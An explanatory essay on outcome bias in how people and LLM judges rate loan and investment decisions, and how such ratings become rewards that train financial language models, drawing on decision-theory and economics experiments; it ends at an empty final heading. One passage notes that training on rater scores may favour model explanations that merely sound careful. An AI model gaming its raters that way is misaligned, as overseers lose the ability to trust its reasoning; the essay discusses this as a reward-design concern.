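# Outcome bias in human and model judgments used to reward financial decisions

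## Decisions, results and the labels that train a model

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision higher after a good result than after a bad one, beyond what the result reveals about the decision. Baron and Hershey (1988) ran the classic experiments on it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, using medical choices and small gambles. The bias now also matters for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which developers train to pick shares and could train to assess loan applications with the same methods. During training, a person, another model or a formula scores the model's answers, and answers like the high-scoring ones become more common. The grader often knows how a past investment or loan turned out, and if that knowledge affects the score, the model learns partly from luck.

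### One loan, two results

Suppose a bank is considering a $100,000 loan to a small firm. If the firm repays, the bank earns $12,000. If the firm defaults, the bank recovers some of the money and loses $60,000. The loan officer has the firm's accounts, its credit history and a sound estimate that firms like this one default 5% of the time. The expected profit, meaning the average over a great many loans of this kind, is

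0.95 × $12,000 − 0.05 × $60,000 = $11,400 − $3,000 = $8,400

before funding costs (what the bank itself pays for the money it lends). The loan breaks even at the default risk p where the two sides cancel, (1 − p) × $12,000 = p × $60,000, so p = 12,000 / 72,000, or about 16.7%. A 5% risk is well below that, and the officer approves.

The firm has a 95% chance of repaying, in which case the approval looks shrewd, and a 5% chance of defaulting, in which case the bank loses $60,000. The approval is the same decision either way, because the officer read the same papers, made the same estimate and did the same arithmetic. Even after a default, the bank should want the officer to decide the same way again if given only those papers.

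Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known when it was made. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet", and a judge should assess it by its stakes and odds. The standard covers available information even if the decision-maker didn't read it. Suppose the accounts contained a run of missed payments that put the real risk at 25%, and the officer skipped that page. The expected profit is now 0.75 × $12,000 − 0.25 × $60,000, a loss of $6,000. The approval was therefore a poor decision, even though such a loan would be repaid three times out of four.

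The quality of a decision also depends on how much the decision maker can afford to lose. Expected profit is a reasonable yardstick for a bank with thousands of loans, but a lender whom one $60,000 loss would ruin needs a wider margin and could sensibly refuse at 5%. How much the lender can afford to lose is also a fact about the day of the decision, and a later default adds no information about it. Everything a fair grader needs should be in the decision-time file, which is the case record limited to information available on that day.

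### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Suppose the firm defaults, and a reviewer who knows this opens the file a year later. The reviewer may feel that the default was always likely, that the thin cash balance was an obvious warning, and that 5% was a foolish estimate. This is hindsight bias, the belief after learning a result that it was more likely or more foreseeable than it seemed beforehand. The reviewer may instead accept the 5% estimate but still mark the approval down because the firm defaulted.

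Baron and Hershey drew these as two routes from a result to a rating. For the loan they look like this:

- default → reviewer's estimate of the default risk → rating of the approval
- default → rating of the approval

Hindsight bias, an error in estimating a probability, can cause outcome bias, which is an error in rating a decision. A reviewer can also show both by overestimating the risk at the time of the decision and then lowering the rating further because the money was lost.

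The best-known evidence that outcomes can bias judgments through probability estimates is Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students short passages about unfamiliar events, each with four possible endings, and told some of them which ending had happened (often falsely). Students who read about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal without being told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Over 24 such comparisons, being told an ending raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In a follow-up, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists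 one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, and two failures. The 10.8 points are therefore a poor guide to how far a reviewer's estimate would move on a real loan file.

To isolate the direct effect of a result on ratings, Baron and Hershey sorted the information in a case by who has it. Actor Information is known only to the decision maker, such as what a firm's owner told the loan officer in a phone call that never reached the file. Judge Information is known only to the person who evaluates the decision later, such as the fact that the loan defaulted. Joint Information is known to both. Because a result can be legitimate evidence about Actor Information, a clean test removes that category by giving the judge everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, along with the result. If ratings still differ between the good result and the bad one, the result has affected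 them without adding any relevant information.

Ratings differed in those experiments, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same in a larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

Baron and Hershey's main suggestion is that people mark down a losing bet, even when they accept its odds, because they overextend a useful rule. Bad results do often come from bad decisions, so the result is a fair place to start when a judge knows little else. People then apply the same rule when they know everything about the decision. Baron and Hershey also suspect that a result draws attention to the arguments consistent with it. After a share falls, people focus on the regret of having bought it, though the possibility of a fall was just as real on the day of purchase. Some people may also treat luck as a trait, so that a loan officer whose loans go well seems to have a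 gift for it.

Printing "estimated default risk: 5%" at the top of a grading form may keep the outcome from changing the reviewer's estimate of the risk, but it does nothing to stop the outcome from affecting the grade directly.

### How a label becomes a reward

A label is a score, or a choice between two answers, that a rater gives and a developer uses to train or test a model. The reward is the number that training pushes the model to increase. Sometimes the label is the reward, and sometimes a second model learns from the labels and computes the reward.

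Reinforcement learning does this pushing. It is a method in which a program tries things, receives a reward, and shifts toward whatever brought more of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds it shifts toward the pattern that brought more reward, until it heats the room when it is cold and leaves the heater off when it is warm. For a language model, the prompt (here, the loan file and a question about it) corresponds to the room temperature, and the whole written answer corresponds to switching the heater on or off. Training raises the probability of answers that received a high reward and lowers that of answers that received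 a low one, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point. The reward is the only information this training gives the model about what makes a good loan.

A financial model's reward can come from people, another language model, or the result of the investment or loan.

**Human labels.** A bank might show its credit officers two answers to the same loan file, one recommending approval and one recommending refusal, and ask which is better. A model in training writes far more answers than officers can read, so developers use a stock of such choices to train a reward model, which predicts the score a rater would give. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

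P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that the rater chooses A. A one-point lead for A raises it to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for each choice. When A leads by two points, this penalty is about 0.13 if the rater chose A and about 2.13 if the rater chose B. Training therefore moves the scores furthest on the labels that the current scores made improbable.

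Economists know this formula as the binary logit model of choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it recovers an approximation to the raters' preferences, because nobody observes the true reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says more broadly that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the rater was using. Outcome bias can therefore affect the score. If the officer knows beforehand that the firm defaulted, the answer recommending refusal may well win the comparison. If the same officer knows instead that the firm repaid, approval may win, which flips the label even though the file and both answers are word for word the same. A rater who does not know the outcome gives an outcome-blind label, which cannot flip for this reason.

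**LLM judge scores.** An LLM judge is a language model that reads a case, a model's answer or answers, and grading instructions, then returns a score or a preference. This output can train a reward model or serve as the reward itself. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a stock-picking model partly on such scores. Their judge rated whether the retrieved evidence supported the model's reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the decision fitted the evidence. They used the average of the three ratings to calculate the reward. None of the ratings covered how the shares later performed. Other judges might have access to the result, because the prompt includes it or because their training text included later news. Using information from after the decision date, whether from the prompt or the training text, is called look-ahead bias.

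**Realised returns and repayments.** A formula can set the reward instead of a rater. *Trading-R1* (2025), a separate project despite the similar name, starts with a share's log return minus the market's over a fixed period after the decision. If a share goes from $100 to $108 while the market gains 5%, the excess is ln(1.08) − ln(1.05), or about 2.8%. Predicting the direction correctly earns a reward that grows with the size of the move, up to a cap, minus a trading cost. A wrong prediction is penalised. A simpler equivalent for lending would give +$12,000 for an approved loan that is repaid, −$60,000 for one that defaults, and zero for a refusal.

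Converting this number into a training signal can change its meaning. Sun and colleagues had their model write eight answers to each prompt, then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). For shares, this usefully removes the general movement of the market. But suppose six of the eight answers approve the loan and two refuse it. Training makes approval more likely after a repayment and less likely after a default, but the division cancels the dollar amounts, so the $60,000 loss has no more effect than the $12,000 gain.

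A computed reward also needs an outcome window, the period after a decision over which its result is measured. Sun and colleagues used ten days. *FinSMART* (2026), a system that reads financial news for trading signals, used same-day returns for training because they matched an article's tone much better than next-day returns did, and used next-day returns for testing. Loans run for years, so with a twelve-month window, a firm that pays on time for a year and defaults in month eighteen counts as a success. Short records also tend to miss tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Refused applicants leave no repayment record, so lending data have selective labels, meaning that results exist only for some choices.

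It is tempting to think that a computed reward escapes outcome bias, since a formula has no feelings about a default. But it contains nothing except the outcome. Sun and colleagues are frank about this, and warn that "positive returns may stem from luck rather than sound analysis". They write the observed return as

r = r* + ξ

where r* is the value that the reasoning justified and ξ is market noise. For the approved loan, r* is the expected profit of $8,400. Repayment brings in $12,000, so the noise is plus $3,600. Default brings a loss of $60,000, so the noise is minus $68,400. No single approval ever pays $8,400, which is the one figure that describes the decision.

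## How much one result says about a decision

When a reviewer can't see how carefully a loan officer worked, a default justifies some suspicion, because loans approved by officers who skip steps default more often. Only suspicion beyond that level is outcome bias, so measuring the bias requires estimating how much suspicion one default justifies.

In 1988, Baron and Hershey discussed an experiment by Mitchell and Kalb in which nurses read about another nurse's lapse, such as leaving a bed rail down. The readers' judgments of responsibility depended on whether harm followed, such as the patient falling out of bed. Baron and Hershey were careful to note that this isn't necessarily bias, because a fall is also a clue to things that the nurse at the bedside knew and the readers didn't, such as whether the patient was alert.

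Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, argued that research on people who judge by results had failed to establish that doing so was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, objected that their criticism rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", and that researchers can study judgment by results without settling whether it is a bias. An example of affirming the consequent is reasoning that because careless officers' loans default and this loan defaulted, its officer was careless. That conclusion does not follow deductively, but the default still makes carelessness more probable, by an amount that can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

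### What one default is worth

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) applies it to courts, which often have to judge a decision after the harm is done. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the decision was bad, divided by its probability if the decision was good. Multiplying the prior odds of a bad decision by this ratio gives the new odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same, so the result is irrelevant to whether the decision was bad.

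Wittlin imagines 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad, where 75% of the good decisions turn out well and 75% of the bad ones turn out badly. A bad result is then three times as likely after a bad decision as after a good one (75% versus 25%), so one bad result raises the probability that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%, and one good result lowers it to 25%. Loan results are much less informative, because borrowers repay most careless loans too.

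Suppose that 4% of the loans approved by careful underwriters (the staff who assess applications) default, and 8% of those approved by careless ones. The bank believes that 20% of its approvals are careless but can't see which. After one default,

P(careless | default) = (0.20 × 0.08) / (0.20 × 0.08 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 0.016 / 0.048 ≈ 33%

and after one repayment,

P(careless | repaid) = (0.20 × 0.92) / (0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.96) = 0.184 / 0.952 ≈ 19%

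In a thousand such approvals, 48 loans default, and careful underwriters approved 32 of those. A reviewer who marks every defaulted approval as careless is wrong about two-thirds of them, even though carelessness doubles the risk of default. If the bank trusts its underwriters more and puts the initial probability of carelessness at 5%, a default raises it only to about 10%. A single repayment is even weaker evidence, and it takes about 16 repayments to offset one default.

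The same probabilities can be used to calculate a fair rating. Suppose a reviewer would give a careful approval 8 out of 10 and a careless one 3. When the reviewer can't see which it was, the fair rating is a weighted average of the two, which is about 6.3 after a default and about 7.0 after a repayment. The evidence justifies that 0.7-point gap, and a reviewer who rated both loans the same would be ignoring it. If the reviewer's ratings differ by 2 points, the remaining 1.3 points are outcome bias.

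### When the reviewer can see everything

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, worked out how this inference should change once the judge sees the decision itself. In their experiment, one player (the agent) could pay to improve another player's chance of winning a prize on the roll of a die. One number won by default and the agent could buy up to four more, so buying x numbers gave a (1 + x)/6 chance of winning. In their model, the judge estimates the agent's usual effort, which is the average number bought over many rounds, and initially considers every average from 0 to 4 equally likely.

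If the judge sees only the result, a win is evidence that the agent is generous. By the model's formulas, the estimate should rise from 2 to about 2.4 after a win and fall to about 1.6 after a loss. But if the judge also sees that the agent bought exactly two numbers, the best estimate is 2 after either result, because generosity can affect the result only through how many numbers the agent buys.

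In Brownback and Kuhn's model, a biased judge counts the result a second time, as if it were a separate signal. A judge who does this fully estimates about 2.06 after a win and 1.94 after a loss, a gap of 0.11 before rounding. Brownback and Kuhn paid 100 online participants to make such estimates about real agents, and a win raised the estimates by 0.16 on average, with a standard error of 0.06. This is close enough to the model's prediction to make double counting a plausible explanation, but the measured effect is too imprecise to rule out others.

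A reviewer who has the complete loan file and the officer's reasons, and who knows that the risk of default was 5%, can learn nothing about the approval from the default. Wittlin gives a starker example, in which a father managing his children's money bets half of it on black at roulette. The chance of losing is 52.6%, and winning wouldn't make the bet any more prudent. A single result also can't show how much risk was worth taking at a given price. If one treatment costs $1,000,000 and saves a dying patient 25% of the time, and another costs $50,000 and saves the patient 15% of the time, one patient's survival doesn't show which treatment was the better choice.

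Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, doubts that seeing the evidence makes the outcome uninformative. Reviewers rarely see all the evidence. A long-serving railway employee, for example, knows things about a stretch of track that no short briefing can convey. Hedden also argues that a reviewer who has all the evidence may misjudge what it supports, and that the outcome can help correct the mistake. In Hedden's example, an analyst has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember which of two versions of a formula is correct. One version puts the risk of cancer after exposure at 99.9% and the other at 0.1%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the analyst should become much more confident in the first version. Reviewers are not perfect reasoners, and Hedden isn't sure that even a perfect reasoner could always do without this kind of help.

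The argument is sound, and it applies to lending because nobody can read the true probability of default from a set of accounts. But Bayes' rule limits how much one result should change an estimate. Suppose a reviewer has read the whole file and is evenly split between a 4% risk and an 8% risk, for an average of 6%. After a default, the reviewer should be 67% confident in the higher figure, which raises the average to about 6.7%. After a repayment, the average should be just under 6%. Hedden's argument doesn't justify a jump from 6% to 20%, and Hedden accepts that people can adjust too far. The outcome changes the estimate so much in the cancer case only because the two candidate probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%, and a credit file seldom leaves such a wide range. A reviewer who knows the odds exactly, as in the roulette case, should not adjust the estimate at all.

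### How many results it takes

One result is weak evidence, but many results together can be strong. Suppose the bank wants to tell the careless group of underwriters from the careful group by their defaults alone. A common standard asks for a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when the groups are equally good (5% significance) and detects the real difference 80% of the time (80% power). For default rates p₁ and p₂, the number of loans needed in each group is roughly

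n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 4% and 8%, this is 7.84 × 0.112 / 0.0016, or about 550 loans per group. With only 100 loans each, the careless group would show no more defaults than the careful one about one time in seven.

A bank that already knew both rates and only wanted to classify one underwriter would need fewer loans. If the underwriter is careless, the bank would need roughly 270 loans on average to go from 20% to 95% confidence of this.

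Investment records take longer. Analysts often summarise one by its information ratio, the average yearly return above a benchmark divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. A manager who beats the market by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4%, has an information ratio of 0.5. The t-statistic measures how large the average is compared with its own margin of error, and a value of 2 is the usual threshold for taking a record seriously. Over T years,

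t = information ratio × √T

so 0.5 × √T = 2, and T = 16 years. Even this is generous, because only about half of the managers with that much skill would reach a t-statistic of 2 in sixteen years. Giving them an 80% chance of passing the 5% test takes about 31 years. In any single year, such a manager has a 31% chance of trailing the market. Over ten trading days, about the length of the window that Sun and colleagues used to reward their stock-picking model, the same skill would beat the benchmark only about 54% of the time.

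All these calculations assume that the results are independent, meaning that once the quality of the decisions is fixed, one result carries no information about another. Two unrelated defaults raise the probability that an underwriter's decisions are poor from 20% to 50%. But if both borrowers supplied the same factory and the factory closed, the second default adds almost no evidence about the underwriter.

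Even a weak correlation between defaults matters when there are many loans. If every pair in a group of n loans has a default correlation of just 0.01, the variance of the group's default rate is 1 + (n − 1) × 0.01 times what it would be if the loans were independent. For 550 loans that factor is about 6.5, so they carry only as much information as 85 independent loans. The equivalent number can never exceed 100, however many loans the bank makes in the same economy, so the bank needs results from other years or regions. The problem is smaller when both groups of loans are made in the same town in the same year, because a recession then affects both and largely cancels out of the comparison.

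A few thousand recorded share-price results may also contain far fewer independent ones, because ten-day windows that start one day apart have nine days in common, and companies in the same industry tend to rise and fall together.

The loan comparison also requires the underwriters to have similar applicants. If a bank sends its hardest cases to its best underwriters, those underwriters' loans may default as often as those of careless colleagues. A strategy with tail risk can also have an excellent t-statistic for years.

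### Results as a check on opinion

There is still a serious case for relying on results, because nothing else is independent of what raters believe. The 4% and 8% in the lending example could only have come from a record of repayments and defaults. Credit officers might all wrongly believe that a thin cash balance is a danger sign, and asking more officers with the same training would only produce more agreement. Hedden makes a related point about rules for weighing evidence, that "track record matters". Baron and Hershey compare the situation to drawing cards. If nobody knows how many red cards are in the deck, people can learn about it from each draw, but they learn nothing by drawing from an ordinary deck and putting the card back each time. Lenders are usually in the first situation.

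Baron and Hershey point out that results are especially useful when the decision maker has a motive to deceive the judge. Wittlin gives the example of a police officer who claims to have searched a car because it smelled of burnt marijuana. Finding burnt marijuana makes the claim more believable, and finding none makes it less so. The same concern applies to a language model trained on raters' scores, since training may favour explanations that merely sound careful. A default rate is useful here because it doesn't depend on how well an explanation is written.

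Measuring results involves some judgment, because someone has to choose the outcome window, the benchmark and the definition of default. But a bank can make those choices before any results come in and apply them to every loan, which makes it much harder to skew them in favour of one decision.

This is a good argument for pooling results, but a poor one for grading each approval by its own result. Default rates over hundreds of comparable loans can expose a bad lending rule, or show that outcome-blind labels are missing something. Wittlin notes that courts accept large statistical samples more readily than single outcomes, but hesitate to draw conclusions from those samples about any individual decision. Banks have reason to be similarly cautious. If 8% of an underwriter's loans default where careful work would have produced 4%, the bank should retrain the underwriter. But about half of those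 defaults would have happened anyway, and the bank can't tell which ones from the default rate.

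## Experiments in which raters knew the odds

Baron and Hershey tested for outcome bias by showing raters the choice, the odds and the result together. Later researchers repeated the test with real money, and some added a comparison group that judged the decision without knowing the result.

### Surgery, roulette and playing cards

Baron and Hershey first asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, the decision was to perform a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Over seven matched pairs of cases, the students rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average after a success than after a failure. This probably understates the effect, because every student saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first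 answer and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues did not use this design in their replication, which had 692 participants.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether results should count. Seven said no, but they still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but all four had favoured successes, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. Raters' claims to have ignored a result are therefore poor evidence that they did.

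Some students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the case description said. Raters have no reason to suspect this of someone betting on a fair roulette wheel, so Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to judge a set of simple gambles. In one, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, raters gave the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. They also rated taking the $200 higher when the gamble would have lost (15.1) than when it would have won (9.3). Similarly, an investor who sensibly passes on a share could be rated lower if the price later doubles.

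In another experiment, Baron and Hershey paired the better decision with the worse result. They asked 111 students whether they would let a classmate choose card decks for them in a game that paid $20 for each red card. Some read that the classmate drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck, whichever color the first card was. Switching was a better decision after a black card, which is a reason to leave the mystery deck, than after a red card, which is a reason to stay. But when both cards were red, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. When both were black, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

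### Rewarding an agent for luck

In a laboratory in Tilburg, in the Netherlands, economists tested the bias with real investments. They sorted 134 students into 67 pairs, each with a client and an agent who invested 100 points for the client. The agent decided how much to put into a risky asset, which had a one-in-three chance of returning 250% and otherwise lost the whole stake. Its expected return was

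1/3 × 250% − 2/3 × 100% ≈ 16.7%

If the agent invested 60 points, the client finished the round with either 250 or 40 points. The client then decided how much of a separate 100 points to give the agent as a reward.

In 34 pairs, the client chose the reward knowing only how much the agent had invested. In the other 33, the client also knew the result, which depended on a random draw. Each pair played five rounds together, so even a selfish client had a reason to reward the level of investment he or she wanted to see again, though no client had a reason to reward the random draw.

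| Average reward, in points | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Client knew the result | 28.78 | 10.54 |
| Client did not know the result | 18.72 | 18.94 |

Clients who knew the result gave almost three times as much after a win as after a loss. The clients in the bottom row serve as a check because they could not respond to the draw. Their rewards were almost identical in winning and losing rounds.

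The averages mix small investments with large ones. When the researchers held the amount invested constant, a win still added 16.6 points to the reward. After a win, clients also gave 0.46 points more for each extra point invested, while after a loss the amount invested made no measurable difference. This gives agents a reason to take more risk. The sample is fairly small, with 165 rewards from 33 informed clients, and when each of the five rounds was analyzed separately, the gap between wins and losses was statistically significant in three.

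Clients who have just made money may want to share it, whatever they think of the decision. The same researchers therefore ran an online survey with no money to share. They asked 297 Americans to imagine that an adviser had put either $1,500 or $8,500 of $10,000 into the same risky asset and the rest into a safe one. Participants learned that the investment had succeeded, that it had failed, or nothing about the result. Those who knew the result rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the outcome in two separate questions, with the key words emphasised, so they could easily say that they disliked a reckless choice but were pleased about the money.

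People who knew no result rated the cautious decision 4.39 out of 7 on average and the risky one 2.39. A good result raised both ratings strongly, and a bad one lowered them more modestly. For the cautious decision, ratings after a failure did not differ significantly from ratings without a result. Asking separate questions therefore did not prevent outcome bias, even though it ruled out the most innocent explanation, that people use the word "decision" to mean the whole episode.

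In Heidelberg, student clients had to say before the investment what they would count as a good decision, which neither of the experiments above required. Each client first stated what share of the money they took each of five strategy labels to mean, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and then picked one strategy. An agent then invested up to €10 for the client in the same kind of risky asset. The client saw the request, the amount invested and the result, and sent the agent one of four messages, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

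The researchers counted an agent as obedient if the investment fell within the range the client had given for the chosen label. Among the 162 clients, those whose agent obeyed but lost gave an average rating of 0.6, where zero is neutral, and those whose agent disobeyed but won gave 1.1. Obedience raised ratings significantly after a loss, when disobedient agents averaged −0.2, but made no significant difference after a win.

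Clients had to work out for themselves whether the agent had obeyed, so some may have missed or forgiven a small departure from a vague label like "balanced". That could explain why obedience had little effect, but not why a random draw had a larger one.

### When ratings determine pay

Another group of researchers ran three experiments with 501 students to test whether raters judge more carefully when their ratings have consequences for the person rated. Each client first chose between a safer and a riskier lottery with the same average prize. A decision maker learned which one the client preferred, then made a similar choice on the client's behalf. The client then gave the decision maker a rating from 1 to 7. There were twelve rounds, each with a new partner.

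The ratings were only feedback in one experiment but determined pay in another, where the decision maker with the best average rating in a session earned 80 points, the next three earned 60, 40 and 20, and those below eighth place earned nothing. In both experiments, the clients saw the choice as well as the result, and some groups also saw a ranking of every client's results. The table gives the difference in average rating between choices that did and did not match the client's preference, then between above-average and below-average results.

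| | Rating gap for matching the client's preference | Rating gap for a good result | Choices that matched the client's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 1.15 | 1.72 | 75.7% |
| Feedback only, ranking shown | 1.09 | 1.71 | 66.0% |
| Ratings determined pay | 0.38 | 1.78 | 76.1% |
| Ratings determined pay, ranking shown | 0.14 | 2.64 | 56.5% |

Without the ranking, the effect of results hardly changed when pay was at stake (1.72 against 1.78), but clients gave much less credit for respecting their wishes, so results dominated the ratings. With both pay and a ranking, results also had a larger effect in absolute terms. The ranking contained no useful information, because each client's result was an independent draw, but it may have made the results harder to ignore.

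Decision makers departed from their clients' wishes more often when the ranking was added, but not when ratings only determined their pay. With the ranking, the share of choices that matched those wishes fell from 76.1% to 56.5%. It fell most, from 70.2% to 38.6%, when the decision maker personally preferred the other lottery. Without ratings, 66.7% of choices matched, so ratings had helped when used only as feedback, but ratings that closely followed results were associated with worse service than no ratings.

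It is unclear how much of this fall the ratings caused, because decision makers also saw the ranking. In the feedback-only experiment, the ranking lowered matching choices by almost ten percentage points without changing the ratings. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed part of the fall to biased ratings and part to a direct effect of the ranking. They ran the feedback-only experiment online and the paid one in a laboratory, so pay may not be the only reason the results differed.

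In the remaining experiment, clients saw the result but not the choice, and could legitimately have used the result as evidence of the choice. Prizes far from the average were more likely to come from the riskier lottery, so a client who wanted safety should have been suspicious of a very large prize as well as a very small one. Instead, clients mostly gave higher ratings after larger prizes, and the pattern was almost the same whether they wanted safety or risk. Without the ranking, their average rating was 2.47 after a low prize, 4.58 after a middling one and 5.72 after a high one.

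### Punishing bad luck

In the dice game that Brownback and Kuhn used to study beliefs, players could also punish the agent. A player began with $7 and won another $6 if one of their numbers came up. The agent began with $13 and could buy the player up to four extra numbers at 50 cents each. After seeing how many the agent had bought, the player could pay 25 cents for each dollar taken from the agent, up to $4. Partners changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

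When players saw the roll before choosing the punishment, a win reduced the punishment by $0.67 on average, and each number the agent bought reduced it by $0.36. A win therefore reduced the punishment by nearly as much as two purchased numbers (0.67 / 0.36 ≈ 1.9). When players chose the punishment before seeing the roll, each number reduced it by $0.57, which suggests that players pay more attention to the agent's decision when they can't see the result. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence for outcome bias, with a p-value of 0.08, or 0.13 in a stricter test that allows for similarities within each session.

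These errors were harmful because punishment changed how many numbers agents bought in the next round. An extra dollar of punishment led agents who had bought fewer than four numbers to buy 0.12 more. Agents who had already bought all four, the most they could buy, responded by buying about 0.2 fewer.

Brownback and Kuhn also let some players choose whether to see the roll before they punished. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% paid 25 cents to look. Most seem either not to have realised that seeing the roll would distort their judgment or not to have minded. Agents better understood that it would affect their punishment. When they controlled what the player saw, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% were willing to pay to show a win. Showing a win reduced the punishment by $0.34 to $0.44, depending on the statistical model. A financial adviser who chooses when to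 report a portfolio's performance could similarly report gains more often than losses.

The people in this research who most resemble hired raters are 99 online participants who had no stake in the game, though they were not professional reviewers. They received $3.50 and could spend 10 cents of it to take a dollar from an agent. A win reduced their punishments by $0.28, even though they had no money riding on the roll. Each purchased number reduced punishments by $0.20, so a win had about the same effect as 1.4 purchased numbers.

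### When the better choice usually looks worse

If good decisions led to good results most of the time, biased bonuses would still favour good decisions on average. Loewenfeld (2025), in *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting*, designed lotteries for which this is not true. An agent chooses one of two lotteries for a client, who sees what both paid and decides whether the agent gets a £10 bonus. In one pair, three states are equally likely:

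| State | Better lottery | Worse lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.80 | £0.10 |
| 2 | £9.80 | £20.00 |
| 3 | £0.90 | £9.00 |

The better lottery has the same three prizes as the worse one, with 80 pence added to each, so anyone who prefers more money should choose it. But the prizes are matched to the states differently, and the better lottery pays less than the worse one in two of the three states. A client who rewards the choice that paid more will therefore usually reward the worse choice.

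Loewenfeld models the client's judgment as a weighted average. If λ (lambda) is the weight on the result, the better lottery's perceived advantage is

λ × (difference in what the two lotteries paid) + (1 − λ) × (difference in their value beforehand)

and the client awards the bonus for choosing it if the total is zero or more. If the client values money in proportion to its amount, the difference beforehand is £0.80. In state 2, the better lottery pays £10.20 less, so the total is negative once λ exceeds 0.80 / 11.00, or about 7%. In state 3 the threshold is about 9%. A client who puts only 10% of the weight on results would therefore reward the better lottery in one state out of three and the worse lottery in two. The agent would have a reason to choose the worse lottery even though the client would never choose it.

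Loewenfeld reports a result of this kind from an earlier experiment, in which clients chose the better lottery for themselves but gave agents an incentive to choose the worse one. Agents expected these incentives, but most chose the better lottery anyway. Those who reasoned more strategically were more likely to choose the worse one for the bonus. (In the seminar abstract, the bonus goes more often to the "dominant" (better) lottery, but this appears to be a slip, because the abstract's next sentence calls the incentives perverse.)

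The 2025 experiment was meant to test whether the problem persists when clients can influence the same agent over repeated choices. Loewenfeld also planned to show clients a summary of the incentives they had created and let them revise their bonuses, which would help distinguish mistakes from deliberate policies. The registry entry, *Outcome Bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting 3*, gave a target of 880 participants. When last updated in February 2026, it listed the trial as completed but included no paper or public data.

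### Other explanations for the gap

Fairness is a plausible alternative explanation for the Tilburg rewards. A client who wins may feel uncomfortable about being much richer than the agent, and may share the gain without thinking any better of the decision. The researchers compared the rewards with a standard model of people who dislike inequality. The model fits the data only if most clients strongly dislike being richer than the agent after a win but only mildly dislike it after a loss. Since chance decided who won, there is no reason to expect the two groups to differ in this way.

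A simpler explanation is that people are more generous when they have more money. After a loss, a client whose agent invested 80 points has less than one whose agent invested 20, so rewards should have been smaller after larger failed investments. They weren't, but with only 33 clients, this is weak evidence by itself. The online survey and the Heidelberg messages are stronger evidence against this explanation because neither let the client transfer money.

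Brownback and Kuhn's outsiders provide even better evidence. They were always poorer than both the player and the agent, and punishing made them poorer, so they could not have been trying to improve their own position. They could conceivably have wanted to narrow the gap between the other two, but that would not explain why luck also affected paid guesses about the agent's usual effort. Disappointment, at least in its ordinary form, is also an unlikely explanation, because the outsiders had not won or lost anything.

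Participants may also use the result because they assume from its being mentioned that the experimenter wants them to. According to the paper on the online survey, good and bad results were equally prominent, so a wish to please should have produced effects of similar size, but it didn't. That argument isn't decisive, since people could believe that an experimenter cares more about successes. A wish to please doesn't as easily explain why players spent their own money to see the roll, or why luck affected guesses that earned a $1 bonus only if they were accurate.

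Mistaken beliefs about the agent explain part of luck's effect on punishment, but probably only a small part. In the guessing task, each number the agent bought raised the guess by 0.46 and a win raised it by 0.16, so a win had about a third of the effect of one number. In the outsiders' punishments, a win had about 1.4 times the effect of one number. If luck affected punishment only by changing beliefs about the agent, the two ratios should be similar. On these estimates, beliefs would account for roughly a quarter of the effect, though the two tasks had different participants and both estimates of the effect of winning have wide margins of error. The rest looks more like the direct effect of results on ratings that Baron and Hershey described.

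### Why good luck had the stronger effect

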